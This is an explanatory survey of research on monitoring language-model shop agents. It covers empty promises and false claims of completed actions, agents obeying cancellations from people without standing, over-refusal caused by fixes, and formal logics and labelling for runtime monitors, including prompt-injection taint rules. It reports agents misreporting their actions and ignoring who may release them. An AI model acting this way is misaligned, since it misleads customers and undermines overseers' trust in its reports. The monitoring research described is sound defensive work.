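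Tang and colleagues sent each model 293 requests, such as "Tell me when the CI run on my PR finishes" (a CI run automatically tests a programmer's code). They used five setups: no tools; basic tools such as a clock and a calculator; and the basic tools plus one of a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to send tickets to human staff. In half of the runs, the instructions also stated what the agent could do after its reply. They tested four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and, in a separate experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

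With no tools and no information about their situation, the open models failed in 45.9% of responses, making empty promises in 37.2% and falsely claiming completed actions in 8.7%. Individual models' failure rates ranged from 35.5% to 59.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate was lower, at 4.4%, mostly because it told users that it couldn't do what they asked. Adding a scheduler reduced the open models' failure rate to 14.8%, but adding memory reduced it only to 28.8%. With memory, 10.4% of responses falsely claimed a completed action, typically that the agent had saved a preference.

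These figures are for a general assistant. When the researchers told the models to act as customer support for a utility company, the failure rate without tools fell to 30.6%, because the models declined more often. Of the promises they did make, 27.3% were that a colleague or a team would do something, compared with 1.3% for the general assistant. Ticket tools eliminated the empty promises of this kind, which suggests that a shop should give its agent a working route to human staff before considering reminders.

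The researchers tried three fixes. They told the model what it would be able to do after replying; they gave it a "capability card" that also ordered it to call the right tool or say no; and they ran a checker on each finished reply and had the model rewrite any that failed. They also measured over-refusal, because a fix can make a model decline requests it could have handled. The table gives changes in percentage points for the open models. Over-refusal is impossible without tools, because the agent can't do anything users ask for.

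| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Over-refusal, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting looks best, although it raised over-refusal by 5 points in the memory setup. The comparison also favours rewriting somewhat, because the same checker chose the replies to rewrite and scored the results. Rewriting corrects only what the agent says, so if a reply promises a reminder that the agent never scheduled, the reply becomes honest but the user still gets no reminder. None of the fixes got the models to reliably make the calls that their promises required.

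The checker combines a language model with fixed rules. The model extracts promises from the reply without knowing which tools the agent has, and the rules compare each promise with the setup. The model was GPT-6.1 Sol, so it also judged its own replies. Two people labelled 300 responses, 100 of them twice. The checker caught 92% of the failures they identified, but only 69% of its alarms were correct. Most of the false alarms were replies that the annotators judged to be honest refusals or clarifying questions. If every such disagreement is counted as a false alarm, the failure rate falls from 45.9% to 31.5%.

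More than half of the 293 requests came from hand-written templates. The failure rate was about 52% for these, 26% for requests adapted from voice-assistant commands, and 12% for those from a customer-support collection. The researchers also searched two large collections of real chats and found no usable requests, because people were asking chatbots to write things and seldom to act later. The 45.9% figure therefore describes what happens when users ask for follow-up, but it gives little indication of how often they ask.

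The researchers also looked for empty promises in a sample of 49,368 replies from real chats in 2023 and 2024. They ran the checker on the 6,569 replies with promise-like wording and on a random 1,994 of the others, and extrapolated a rate of 2.7 empty promises per thousand replies. People then reviewed 49 of the checker's findings and confirmed only 7. Many of the rest were promises in stories, emails or role-play that the user had asked for. A shop's agent writes fewer stories, but it may well draft messages for customers to send, and a promise in such a draft, such as "I'll pay you on Friday", is the customer's rather than the agent's.

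### Who can let the agent off

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that are able to keep their promises, in a company chat channel where several people talk to one assistant. Alice asks the assistant to book a meeting room once the agenda is final, and it agrees. Later, someone tells it not to bother. The right response depends on whether that person has *standing*, the power to release the assistant from this promise. Alice has standing, as does anyone she has named to decide for her or anyone the operator's policy authorises. Her manager does not have it merely by outranking her.

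An assistant can mistakenly drop the promise because someone without the authority to cancel it said to, or carry it out after Alice has already released it. Measuring only one of these mistakes would be misleading, because an assistant could avoid the first by ignoring every cancellation, or the second by obeying every one.

The researchers scripted 1,440 episodes, used 360 to tune their prompts, and reported results on the other 1,080. They varied who cancelled, how directly, whether a written policy said who may cancel, and how much unrelated chat came before the agenda was final. The researchers wrote the assistant's promise themselves, so it was the same in every version of a task. Software scored most of the outcome by checking whether the assistant made the promised tool call.

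Without a policy, the smaller models tended to carry out promises they no longer owed. When the person it had made a promise to cancelled it directly, Qwen3.5-9B still carried it out in 69% of runs. In the transcripts, it acknowledges the cancellation ("Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday.") and then books the room a few turns later. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never carried out a cancelled promise, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when an ordinary colleague told it to, and GPT-6.1 Sol did the same in 83%.

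Plain forgetting and a flaw in the test account for part of those two figures. Qwen3.8-27B also dropped 31% of promises that nobody had cancelled, and GPT-6.1 Sol dropped 17%. All of GPT-6.1 Sol's drops were in a task that asked the assistant to post an announcement without supplying the text, where asking for the text was a reasonable response. Even so, both models dropped promises far more often after a colleague's direct instruction than when nobody had cancelled them.

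Most models also let a bystander reverse a valid cancellation. When Alice cancelled and a colleague then wrote "go ahead with it after all", five of the six models acted on the colleague's word in 67% to 100% of runs without a policy, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in only 8%. The models often booked the room immediately, before the agenda was final, ignoring Alice's original condition as well as her cancellation.

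The one-paragraph written policy said that only the requester, or someone the requester had named, could cancel, and that the assistant should check with the requester if anyone else tried. On the larger models, it raised the share of runs with a fully correct response from 35% to 63% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 50% to 81% for GPT-6.1 Sol. It did little to stop the smaller models from carrying out promises they no longer owed, and GPT-6 Luna did so more often with the policy (49%) than without it (21%).

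To find out why, the researchers gave the models correct information about the promise after every message. A note identifying the person owed the promise made models less likely to obey bystanders, but it made some more likely to ignore a real cancellation. Gemma-4-12B carried out 74% of cancelled promises with the note and 53% without it, apparently because the note still listed an open promise to Alice after she had cancelled. When the note also recorded the cancellation, the figure fell to 32%. The policy states who may cancel a promise, but the smaller models mainly lacked a reliable record of what had already happened.

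Most of these runs had the models' step-by-step reasoning turned off. With reasoning on, Gemma carried out only 9% of the promises it had been released from, but it became much more willing to drop a promise because a bystander said so. The figures for small models without reasoning may therefore not predict how an agent that uses reasoning will behave, though such an agent would still need the policy.

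### Keeping a ledger

In the last experiment, the assistants kept the ledger of promises themselves. Each had one tool to add a promise and another to mark it as open, released, done or on hold, and it saw its ledger after every new message. The table compares five models. The researchers left out GPT-6.1 Sol because it didn't carry out released promises in the main test. The middle column is the rate at which assistants dropped promises when someone without standing tried to cancel them, minus the rate at which they dropped promises when nobody had cancelled. The last column uses the written policy in both conditions.

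| Model | Carried out a released promise: no ledger → ledger | Obeyed someone without standing: no ledger → ledger | Fully correct, with policy: no ledger → ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% → 6% | 9% → 67% | 44% → 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% → 0% | 33% → 48% | 63% → 73% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% → 4% | 11% → 55% | 59% → 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% → 24% | −3% → 16% | 35% → 40% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% → 0% | 22% → 31% | 49% → 83% |

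The ledger nearly eliminated one mistake but, without the policy, made the other more common. Models followed their ledger entries, but in 42% to 85% of runs they recorded a release after hearing from someone without the standing to grant one. Adding the policy greatly reduced these false entries for some models, though Llama still made them in 68% of runs. Every model did better with both the ledger and the policy than with the policy alone, but the difference was statistically clear only for GPT-6 Luna.

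The two studies are not independent, because they share most of their authors and use the same model as a judge. Both also rely on English-language scripts and simulated tools. In the ledger study, only the person who received the promise answers the assistant's questions. A shop's chat usually has one customer in it, so disputes over standing should be less common than in a team channel, but couriers, relatives and other staff can also write in about an order.

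The old theory still helped in designing the tests. Its list of operations specifies what counts as a mistake, and software can do much of the scoring by comparing the promise with the tool calls and the names of the speakers. But neither study tests the whole list. For example, no customer assigns a refund to someone else.

The ledger results suggest that relying on the agent's own record is risky for a monitor. If the agent has wrongly marked a refund as released, a monitor that reads the agent's ledger will find nothing owed. The shop could keep a separate ledger that accepts a release only from the customer or someone with authority over the order. Liu proposes that both parties keep a ledger and both sign important changes, but does not test whether this prevents disputes.

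Such a ledger has to start with a record of the promise. Wei and colleagues wrote that record for their assistants, but a shop would have to detect the promise in its agent's prose. The detector in the study by Tang and colleagues missed about three in ten of the replies in which people had found a promise. It was better at catching failures, but the ledger must also include promises that were sound when the agent made them.

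## Which rules can be stated formally, and which cannot?

The shop can check only the rules that its monitor's language can express, even if every promise and payment reaches the monitor as an event. These languages range from simple ones that handle one tool call at a time to rich ones that can add up a month of payments or trace an influence back through a long chain of messages. Rules in more expressive languages generally take more computation to check, so it helps to know how expressive a language each rule needs.

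| Language | What it adds | A shop rule that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Check on a single call | The call's name and arguments | Never refund more than $200 |
| Propositional LTL | The order of events | Pay no large refund until a supervisor has approved something |
| First-order temporal logic | Particular objects | N1: the approval must be for that order |
| Metric first-order temporal logic | Elapsed time | N2 and N3 |
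| Aggregation | Counts and totals | Unapproved refunds on one order must not total more than $200 |
| Recursion | Chains of any length | Send no customer data outside the shop if a stranger's text influenced the message, however indirectly |

### From one call to a whole history

According to Kekatos and colleagues, typical guardrails for language-model agents deny payments above some amount or restrict the agent to a list of tools. The first kind could enforce a flat $200 limit, but whether N1's exception applies depends on what happened before the call.

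Propositional LTL can require an approval before a refund, but it can't require that both concern the same order, which is why the approval of order 18 could satisfy the rule for the $350 refund on order 17. The five general rules that Kekatos and colleagues ran on recorded attacks have the same weakness. They require an approval before an agent deletes something, disables a protection, pays money, sends data out or operates a device. The events keep only the type of action and the run number, so a confirmation to delete one file would also count as approval to delete another.

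A separate formula for each order solves this for N1, but a rule that links an order, a card and an amount would need one for every combination. First-order logic has variables instead, along with "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃). Metric first-order temporal logic, or MFOTL, combines these with LTL's operators and with time limits. It also has operators for the past, such as *once* (◆), which means "now or at some earlier time". In MFOTL, N1 is:

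□ ∀o ∀a. (refund(o, a) ∧ a > 200 → ◆ approved(o))

In words, whenever the agent refunds an amount *a* above $200 on an order *o*, a supervisor must already have approved a refund for the same *o*. The approval for order 18 therefore no longer permits a refund on a different order. Kekatos and colleagues use the same technique to flag payments to payees who never appeared in the account's records.

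N2 looks forward and needs a time limit:

□ ∀o. (return_accepted(o) → ◇[0,48h] ∃a. refund(o, a))

The position of "∃a" matters. With "for all *a*" at the front of the formula instead, the agent would have to refund every possible amount. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, discuss a similar trap in a rule that a manager must approve each published report within six days. MonPoly, their monitor for MFOTL, takes the negation of a rule and lists everything that satisfies it. If the negated rule asks which managers failed to approve a report, an unapproved report produces infinitely many answers, so MonPoly rejects the formula. The user has to ask for reports that no manager approved. For N2, the equivalent is:

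return_accepted(o) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,48h] EXISTS a. refund(o, a)

Even the correct formula has loopholes. A refund of one cent satisfies it. If a customer returns two items from the same order a day apart, a single refund within both 48-hour periods also satisfies it. Azzopardi, Pace and colleagues discuss this second problem in general terms in *On the Specification and Monitoring of Timed Normative Systems*. When two obligations to do the same thing overlap, the rule's author must decide whether one action fulfils both. One action is enough if the duty is to make sure a door is open, but usually not if the duty is to pay. The shop could close both loopholes by including the item and the amount due in the events.

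N3 needs no further machinery:

□ ∀o. (return_accepted(o) ∧ ¬◇[0,48h] ∃a. refund(o, a) → ◇(48h,72h] voucher(o))

Time limits can also apply to the past. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that an agent may export data only if someone consented to it in the previous 24 hours, and ran MonPoly on a short log. Consent arrives at hour 0, so an export at hour 12 passes and one at hour 48 is a violation. After new consent at hour 50, an export at hour 60 passes. The researchers had to invent this log because none of the three agent-safety benchmarks they examined records real times. The test therefore shows that the language can express such rules, but not how often agents break them. As written, N1 lets an approval from March cover a refund in December. The shop could use the same form of rule to make approvals expire.

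With aggregation, a formal rule can also limit counts and totals. One rule forbids operating a device three times within six hours. When the device was used at hours 0, 2 and 5, MonPoly reported the third use. A rule from Basin and colleagues limits each customer's bank withdrawals to $10,000 in 30 days. In their log, Alice breaks the rule by withdrawing $6,000 on day 10 and another $6,000 on day 30. Charlie withdraws $11,000 in total without breaking it, because his two withdrawals are 40 days apart.

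A total would settle the question that N1 left open, whether the agent may pay two refunds of $150 on one order without approval. The shop would give MonPoly this description of a violation:

(s <- SUM a; o ONCE refund(o, a) AND tp(i)) AND s > 200 AND NOT ONCE approved(o)

In the formula, tp(i) labels each payment with its position in the log. MonPoly works with sets, which cannot contain the same item twice. Without the label, it would count two $150 refunds on one order as one, get a total of $150, and miss the case the shop wanted to catch.

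The last addition is recursion. Suppose the agent reads a supplier's document that contains a hidden instruction, summarises it in a note, looks up some customer records and then sends an email. The email may be carrying out the hidden instruction even though the agent never copied a word of it. A first-order rule can follow such a chain for two steps, or five, by spelling out each one. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write their rules in Datalog, a database language that allows a definition to refer to itself:

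- Tainted(e) if e is untrusted input.
- Tainted(e) if e depends on some e′ and Tainted(e′).

A third rule then denies any external message that is tainted and depends on sensitive data. Datalog evaluation always terminates on a finite set of facts, in time polynomial in the number of facts.

The difficulty with language models is deciding what depends on what. Palumbo and colleagues record each message from a model as depending on everything in the model's history, since nobody can tell which parts influenced it. This cautious approach can block too much. If customers counted as untrusted, a rule against paying refunds that depend on untrusted text would block every refund, because every conversation in the shop includes a customer's message.

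The other languages are still needed even with recursion. Palumbo and colleagues evaluate their rules when the agent is about to act. This works for N1 but not for N2, because an agent violates N2 by failing to act.

### Duties after a violation

The formulas so far describe events that should or should not happen, as they might for a lift or a railway signal. Norms have other features that such formulas can easily leave out.

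N3 is a *contrary-to-duty* obligation, one that arises because the agent has broken another. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) gives a classic example. A person ought not to steal. If he steals, he ought to be punished, and if he doesn't, he ought not to be. Such sets of statements are easy to understand but have caused trouble for decades in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In the "gentle murder" paradox, a harder case, an agent must not kill, but if it kills, it must kill gently. Killing gently is still killing, so an agent that kills is both obliged to kill and forbidden to. Standard deontic logic treats that as a contradiction. In *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025) accept the conflict as long as the agent has already broken one of the two duties.

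The MFOTL version of N3 avoids the paradox because it mentions only returns, refunds and vouchers, not obligations. But it doesn't specify whether a voucher makes up for the late refund. Merging N2 and N3 into one rule, "refund within 48 hours, or send a voucher within the next 24", would lose the priority between the two acts, which is why Azzopardi and colleagues object to this kind of translation. Under the merged rule, an agent that never paid a refund and always sent a voucher would have a perfect record. If the shop keeps the formulas separate, the monitor can distinguish between orders refunded on time, orders for which the agent only sent a voucher, and orders for which it did neither.

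These duties can form longer chains. In a chapter of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), Alechina, Dastani and Logan describe a customer who must pay an invoice within 7 days, or else pay it with 5 percent interest within 15 days, or else with 10 percent within a month. The chapter's formula has 7 percent where its text has 5, and a monitor using that formula would enforce 7 percent without detecting the discrepancy.

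### Exceptions, permissions and definitions

The formula for N1 merges a general ban with its exception. Suppose the shop later lets the agent refund gold members up to $500 without asking. In the scheme of Palumbo and colleagues, the monitor derives "allow" and "deny" separately, and "deny" takes precedence if both apply. A new "allow" rule for gold members would change nothing, because the old ban would still produce a "deny". Somebody would have to rewrite the ban to exclude these refunds.

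*Defeasible* logics avoid such rewriting by letting one rule override another. Soldà and colleagues define an obligation that holds unless there is an explicit permission to do otherwise, so an exception can be added as a permission without changing the obligation. Reasoning with their full logic can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the rules. A restricted version still covers ordinary planning problems with norms and translates into LTL with only a moderate increase in size.

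Their logic also distinguishes an explicit permission to park from a lack of evidence that parking is forbidden. This distinction often makes no difference to a monitor that only looks for violations, but it matters when another rule mentions the permission or when the permission gives somebody else a duty. Azzopardi and colleagues point out that only someone other than the holder can violate a permission. If the shop permits customers to return goods for 30 days, an agent that refuses a return on day 12 has violated the customer's permission. To detect this, the monitor needs a record of the customer's attempt, but many logics record only completed actions.

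Time limits also complicate conflicts between rules. Without them, a duty to do something clearly conflicts with a ban on doing it. But suppose a bank freezes all the shop's refunds from Monday to Wednesday, and the agent must pay one between Tuesday and Friday. The agent can comply with both rules by paying on Thursday, although for two days it has a duty to do something it may not yet do. Azzopardi and colleagues leave open whether this should count as a conflict. *Sound Conflict Analysis for Timed Contract Automata* (2024) presents an algorithm for finding conflicts between timed norms and proves it correct, but the algorithm is incomplete, so it can't settle every case. A monitor doesn't need to resolve conflicts, since it only has to report which rule the agent broke, but whoever reads the report still has to decide whether the agent could have avoided breaking a rule.

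Definitions are the "counts-as" rules mentioned earlier. Alechina and her co-authors show that violations can be written in the same form. A library might have one rule that counts having a late book as violation 1, and another that counts violation 1 as grounds for a fine. Datalog handles such chains easily. The shop could define an approval as an entry in the supervisors' system or a signed email from a supervisor, and later add a third method without changing N1.

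### Does temporal logic misstate the law?

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that temporal logic may be the wrong tool for legal norms because "you must" means something different from "you will". The problem appears in a first attempt at writing a contrary-to-duty rule, such as "if the act is forbidden and happens anyway, make amends". Translating "forbidden" as "never happens" turns the rule into "if the act never happens and happens now, make amends". This condition contradicts itself, so the duty to make amends can never arise.

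Governatori's main argument uses an invented privacy law, modelled on Australian legislation. An organisation may not collect personal information without a court order, but if it does, destroying the information before anyone looks at it is a defence. It may not collect medical information unless it is permitted to collect personal information. If an organisation with no court order collects both kinds on Monday and destroys the personal information on Tuesday, it has a defence for collecting the personal information. But it never had permission to collect the personal information, so collecting the medical information was illegal. He put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all agreed.

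He then translates the law. Since a permission is the absence of a ban, and a ban is "never", a permission becomes "not never", which means "eventually". The result, in words, is:

| The law | His translation |
|---|---|
| Without a court order, collecting personal information is forbidden, but destroying it makes amends | If there is no order, the organisation never collects it, or collects it and later destroys it |
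| A court order permits collecting personal information | If there is an order, the organisation eventually collects it |
| If collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information | If the organisation never collects personal information, it never collects medical information |
| If collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information | If the organisation eventually collects personal information, it eventually collects medical information |

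The organisation's conduct makes all four translated statements true. The third should have been false, but it applies only if the organisation never collects personal information. The organisation broke another rule by collecting that information, so the third statement did not apply.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that only the translation is at fault, and they repeat the reply in their 2018 chapter. "Permitted" plainly doesn't mean "will eventually happen". They skip the permissions and describe the violations directly. With C for a court order, A for collecting personal information, B for destroying it and D for collecting medical information, a sequence of events breaks the law if it satisfies:

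◇(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬◇B)))

The formula for a violation is satisfied if, at some point, there is no court order and the organisation either collects medical information or collects personal information that it never later destroys. Two similar formulas describe full compliance and compliance with amends, and every possible sequence satisfies exactly one of the three formulas.

The reply handles Governatori's case correctly, since the medical information was collected without an order, but its formula has two faults of its own. B is not tied to any particular data, so destroying one person's file excuses the earlier collection of everyone's, which is the same mistake as with order 17. B also has no deadline, so a monitor can report the medical violation immediately but can never report a failure to destroy the personal information. The reply acknowledges that a real law would set a deadline.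 MFOTL could fix both faults.

Governatori anticipated this kind of reply. He concedes that his paradox defeats one translation and doesn't show that LTL can't represent the case. But he calls after-the-fact descriptions of violations "useless", because people must first work out which norms apply when. He also objects that a system always passes a check against rules derived from its own behaviour, but this doesn't apply to the shop, which wrote its rules before the agent did anything. His first objection is partly right. In the formula above, a person has already replaced "permitted to collect personal information" with "has a court order". If parliament added a second ground for permission, such as the patient's consent, somebody would have to find and change every C. A separate definition of "permitted" would reduce that work, but LTL doesn't provide one by itself.

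Alechina and her co-authors have the stronger argument about monitoring, because a monitor only has to identify which sequences of events are violations. Governatori's objection is stronger against using temporal logic to draft and maintain a large body of rules. In the abstract of a later talk, he again argued that temporal logic is unsuitable for real norms. He and Rotolo have also developed an alternative in *Time and Compensation Mechanisms in Checking Legal Compliance* (2019), which adds time to a logic designed for violations and chains of amends.

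### Rules that a log cannot settle

A duty without a deadline is easy to write, but no finite log can show that an agent has broken it, as the section on verdicts explained. MonPoly rejects formulas with an open-ended "eventually". Basin and colleagues suggest adding a very large time limit, but warn that this can change the formula's meaning. A rule that the agent should "usually" pay within a day has the same problem, since later good months could always make up for a bad one. The shop would have to choose a period and a number, such as an average payment time of at most 24 hours over any 30 days. MonPoly's averaging operator could then check the rule.

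By default, MonPoly treats the last entry in a log as the final event, so it reports a violation of N2 for any refund still pending when an auditor exports the log, even if the deadline has not passed. A setting turns this behavior off.

Other rules concern what could have happened, such as "a customer must always be able to cancel a return." If nobody tried to cancel, the log doesn't show whether they could have. Branching-time logics can express such rules by referring to several possible futures, but a log records only one. An engineer could instead check the rule against a model of the software, or test it by trying to cancel a return.

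Equal treatment poses a similar difficulty. Suppose the agent accepts a late return from one customer and refuses the same request from another who differs only in name. Both conversations comply with N1, N2 and N3. The norms in the 2018 chapter classify one sequence of events at a time, and neither sequence is wrong by itself. Computer scientists call requirements that compare several runs *hyperproperties*.

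If both customers are in one log, a first-order rule can solve part of the problem by requiring the same decision for any two returns with the same price, reason and delay. But real customers rarely match so neatly, and the shop may want to know what the agent would have done if this customer had had a different name. That run never took place, so someone has to create it by giving the agent the same request twice with different names. Automated fact-checking has a related gap. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK* that fact-checking systems generally don't indicate whether they would have judged the same claim differently if it had been worded another way.

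Rules about meaning, such as "give no misleading advice", are probably the most important gap for an agent that talks to customers. Kekatos and colleagues roughly gauged this gap by running their five general rules on R-Judge, a collection of 571 records of agents' behaviour that people have labelled safe or unsafe. At least one rule fired on 71 of the 301 unsafe records (23.6%) and 44 of the 270 safe ones (16.3%). An alarm was therefore weak evidence that a record was unsafe, since 62% of the records that set one off were unsafe, compared with 53% of all records. The same rules had caught 71.8% of the recorded attacks mentioned earlier, which were built from tool calls. In most of R-Judge's unsafe records, the harm is in the text, in the form of leaked private information, false statements or dangerous advice.

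The researchers treat the R-Judge result as a limit on what any rule about the structure of a trace can catch. That conclusion seems too strong, since they tested only five rules. In one unsafe record, an agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. None of the five rules covers granting access, so none fired. When the researchers wrote a rule requiring consent before permanent access, MonPoly caught the case. Some of the other misses may also have happened because nobody had written the relevant rule.

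It is harder to state what would count as a violation of a rule against misleading advice. Kekatos and colleagues surveyed 121 works related to formal methods for fact-checking and found that automated systems routinely justify their verdicts, but that the field has no stated criterion for when a justification is correct. A shop can still make parts of the rule precise. For example, it can forbid its agent to give any return period other than 30 days, or to tell a customer that a supervisor has approved a refund when approved(o) is false. The Tuesday message about the coffee machine would break the second of these.

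The general rule looks just as simple in MFOTL:

□ ∀m. (sent(m) → ¬misleading(m))

The formula is correct but of little use, because something outside the logic must decide which messages are misleading. Many ordinary customer-service rules depend partly on such judgements. Palumbo and colleagues translated an airline's policy into Datalog, including a rule that the agent may not book checked bags unless the passenger asked for them. The tool call shows whether the agent is booking bags, but the software has to interpret the conversation to decide whether the passenger asked for them.

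## How do words and tool calls become events that a logic can use?

The airline's monitor had to interpret a conversation because passengers can ask for checked bags in any words they like. Builders of older multi-agent systems mostly avoided this problem by restricting what agents could say. Noriega's *Regulating Virtual Interactions* takes the fish auction in Blanes, Catalonia, as a model. The auctioneer calls out falling prices for a box of fish until a buyer, whose credit the house has already checked, says "mine". Inside the auction house, that word commits the buyer to taking the box and paying for it, so nobody has to ask what the buyer meant.

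Software versions of such places, called electronic institutions, give every message the same format: a type of speech act (such as a request or a promise), a speaker, a hearer, a content and a time. The content can use only the institution's vocabulary, and a program attached to each agent blocks any message the rules don't allow at that point. Two kinds of convention connect the messages to the outside world. *Grounding* conventions match terms to things, for instance by labelling each box with its weight and variety. *Enabling* conventions, which are often contracts, make a message count as an action, so that a winning bid transfers ownership of the fish.

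In a shop built this way, the agent would accept a return by sending something like promise(agent, customer; refund(order 17, $350); Monday 10:00), and a monitor could use the message as it stands. A language-model agent's tool calls are nearly as convenient, since each has a function name and named arguments. Its prose is much harder to use. "I've sorted that out for you" can mean several things, depending on what the customer has just written:

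| Customer's message | Likely meaning of the reply | Event |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I send the coffee machine back?" | The agent accepts the return | return_accepted(order 17) |
| "Has my refund gone through?" | The agent claims to have paid | A claim to compare with the payment records |
| "Can you make sure I get the money by Friday?" | The agent promises to pay | A new commitment with a deadline |
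| "You've spelled my name wrong." | The agent has corrected a name | None that the three norms mention |

Alamdari and colleagues use the term *labelling function* for anything that makes this conversion. It takes the sequence of inputs and outputs so far and returns the set of propositions that are true at the latest step. Hand-written rules, trained classifiers, unit tests, human reviewers and language models can all serve as labelling functions.

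None of them can start until the shop has written its own counts-as convention. It might decide that a message accepts a return if it tells the customer that the shop will unconditionally take back a particular order. Under that convention, "send it in and we'll have a look" doesn't accept a return, so no deadline starts. Two careful readers could still disagree about "That should be fine." Professional fact-checkers face a similar task when they turn a public statement into something they can check. In their survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos and colleagues found no work that formally specifies this step. Existing software can work out what "that" refers to, but it doesn't settle details such as the period a claim covers.

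### Typing tool calls

The simplest labelling function for tool calls is a list of keywords. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools into five risky classes by searching their names for fragments of English. For example, "delete" and "cancel" mark a tool as destructive, while "transfer" and "pay_" mark it as financial. Another list, which includes "confirm" and "verify", identifies approvals.

To test the five classes, the researchers labelled 54 tool names by hand, without looking at which attacks the monitor had caught. Of the classes the keywords assigned, 90% were correct (precision 0.90), and the keywords found 84% of the classes the researchers had assigned (recall 0.84). The main class matched for 47 of the 54 tools. The keywords found every destructive tool, but only seven of the nine financial tools and four of the six that send data out.

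The lists have no entry for "refund", so a shop's tool named issue_refund would produce no event, and the monitor would never report a violation of N1. A tool named verify_address would wrongly count as an approval.

The researchers made a mistake of this second kind. They had included the keyword "ack" to catch acknowledgements, but it also matched the end of "Slack", the name of a chat service. As a result, 595 calls that invited users to Slack or removed them counted as approvals, and each one silenced every later rule in its run. After the correction, detection of successful attacks in the Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%. Harmless look-ups such as get_most_recent_transactions had also counted as payments because they matched the keyword "transaction". Fixing that raised precision from 0.84 to 0.90, but this was measured on the same 54 names, so precision may be a little lower for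 tools the researchers hadn't seen.

They then tested how much the choice of labels affected the results. The table below covers AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads, and STAC, the 483 recorded attacks from earlier sections. The *benign firing rate* is the share of harmless runs in which the monitor raises an alarm.

| Labels | AgentDojo: successful attacks detected | AgentDojo: benign firing rate | STAC: attacks detected |
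|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 70.1% | 29.3% | 71.8% |
| Hand labels for the 54 tools, keywords for the rest | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |
| Keywords, ignoring tools that fit several classes | 69.0% | 26.0% | 61.7% |
| Keywords plus classes they had missed | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |

More accurate labels made the monitor worse at telling attacks from ordinary work. With keyword labels, an alarm was 2.4 times as likely on a successful attack as on a harmless run, but with hand labels it was 1.8 times as likely. The five rules flag any risky action without an earlier approval. AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, and better labels can't supply them, so recognising more risky actions produces more alarms on both attacks and harmless runs.

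N1 also needs the order number and the amount, which a tool's name doesn't supply. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* uses a fixed set of tests for such details. They check whether the agent called a given tool, whether an argument matches a pattern or is below a set number, and whether the tool's result contains certain text. The tests are deterministic and don't use a language model.

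Turning actions into events takes more work when an agent can run any command. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *VIGIL* that such an agent may read the same file through a shell command, a dedicated tool or one field of a larger request. They convert all of these into one kind of event, which contains the action, its named arguments, whether it succeeded, and a short record of the output. The shop needs to record success because a refund call that returns an error doesn't fulfil N2. It has only a handful of tools, so it could write the whole mapping by hand in an afternoon.

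### Labelling what the agent writes

Some text is regular enough to match with fixed patterns. The contracts paper includes a test for whether the agent's output matches a pattern, which would work if the agent always accepted returns with the same stock sentence. On R-Judge, the five generic rules of Kekatos and colleagues had flagged 23.6% of unsafe records. The contracts paper's full set of tests flagged 87.0%, and 97.0% of its alarms were correct. Its rules came from the benchmark's own list of risk types, which probably helped. According to the paper, the records it missed were unsafe because of what the text meant, not because of the procedure the agent followed.

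A shop could also train a classifier on past conversations. *PrefixGuard* (2026) uses learned classes of events, which people label by hand with descriptions such as "write-side action". It keeps rules based on these classes separate from rules based on recorded tool calls and replies. It would help a shop to do the same, so that anyone reading an alarm knows whether it depends on a learned class.

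Alamdari and colleagues instead give a language model the text of a step and a list of propositions, and ask which ones the action satisfies. They measured the accuracy of six models in three simulated environments: a delivery-planning problem (IPC-Trucks), a cooking game (TextWorld), and a set of simple science experiments (ScienceWorld).

| Model | IPC-Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
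| Qwen-7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The paper describes language models as "highly effective" labellers, which fits the last two columns better than the first. All six models are now old, but a newer one might not help much with IPC-Trucks, since the largest model did no better on it than much smaller ones. A likely reason is that many of its rules depend on the state of the truck. For example, the agent may load a package only if every space nearer the door is empty. The instruction to load a package doesn't show which spaces are empty, so the labeller has to work that out from everything loaded and unloaded so far.

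The meaning of a message in a conversation also depends on what came before it. "Yes, go ahead" accepts a return only if the customer has just offered to send something back, and the order number may have come up ten messages earlier. Alamdari and colleagues define the labelling function over the whole history because a single output often gives only part of the information. The shop's labeller should therefore receive the latest message, the conversation so far and the customer's open orders.

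Even the high accuracies are weak evidence of how well a labeller would do on a customer-service chat, because actions in these environments are short commands and people express themselves far less uniformly. On ordinary assistant replies, the promise detector described earlier missed about three in ten of those that contained a promise. Accuracy is also misleading for rare events. If the agent accepts one return in a 200-step trace, a labeller that never reports an acceptance is right about that proposition at 99.5% of steps, yet N2 never comes into force. The shop needs precision and recall for each proposition, like the figures Kekatos and colleagues reported for each class of tool.

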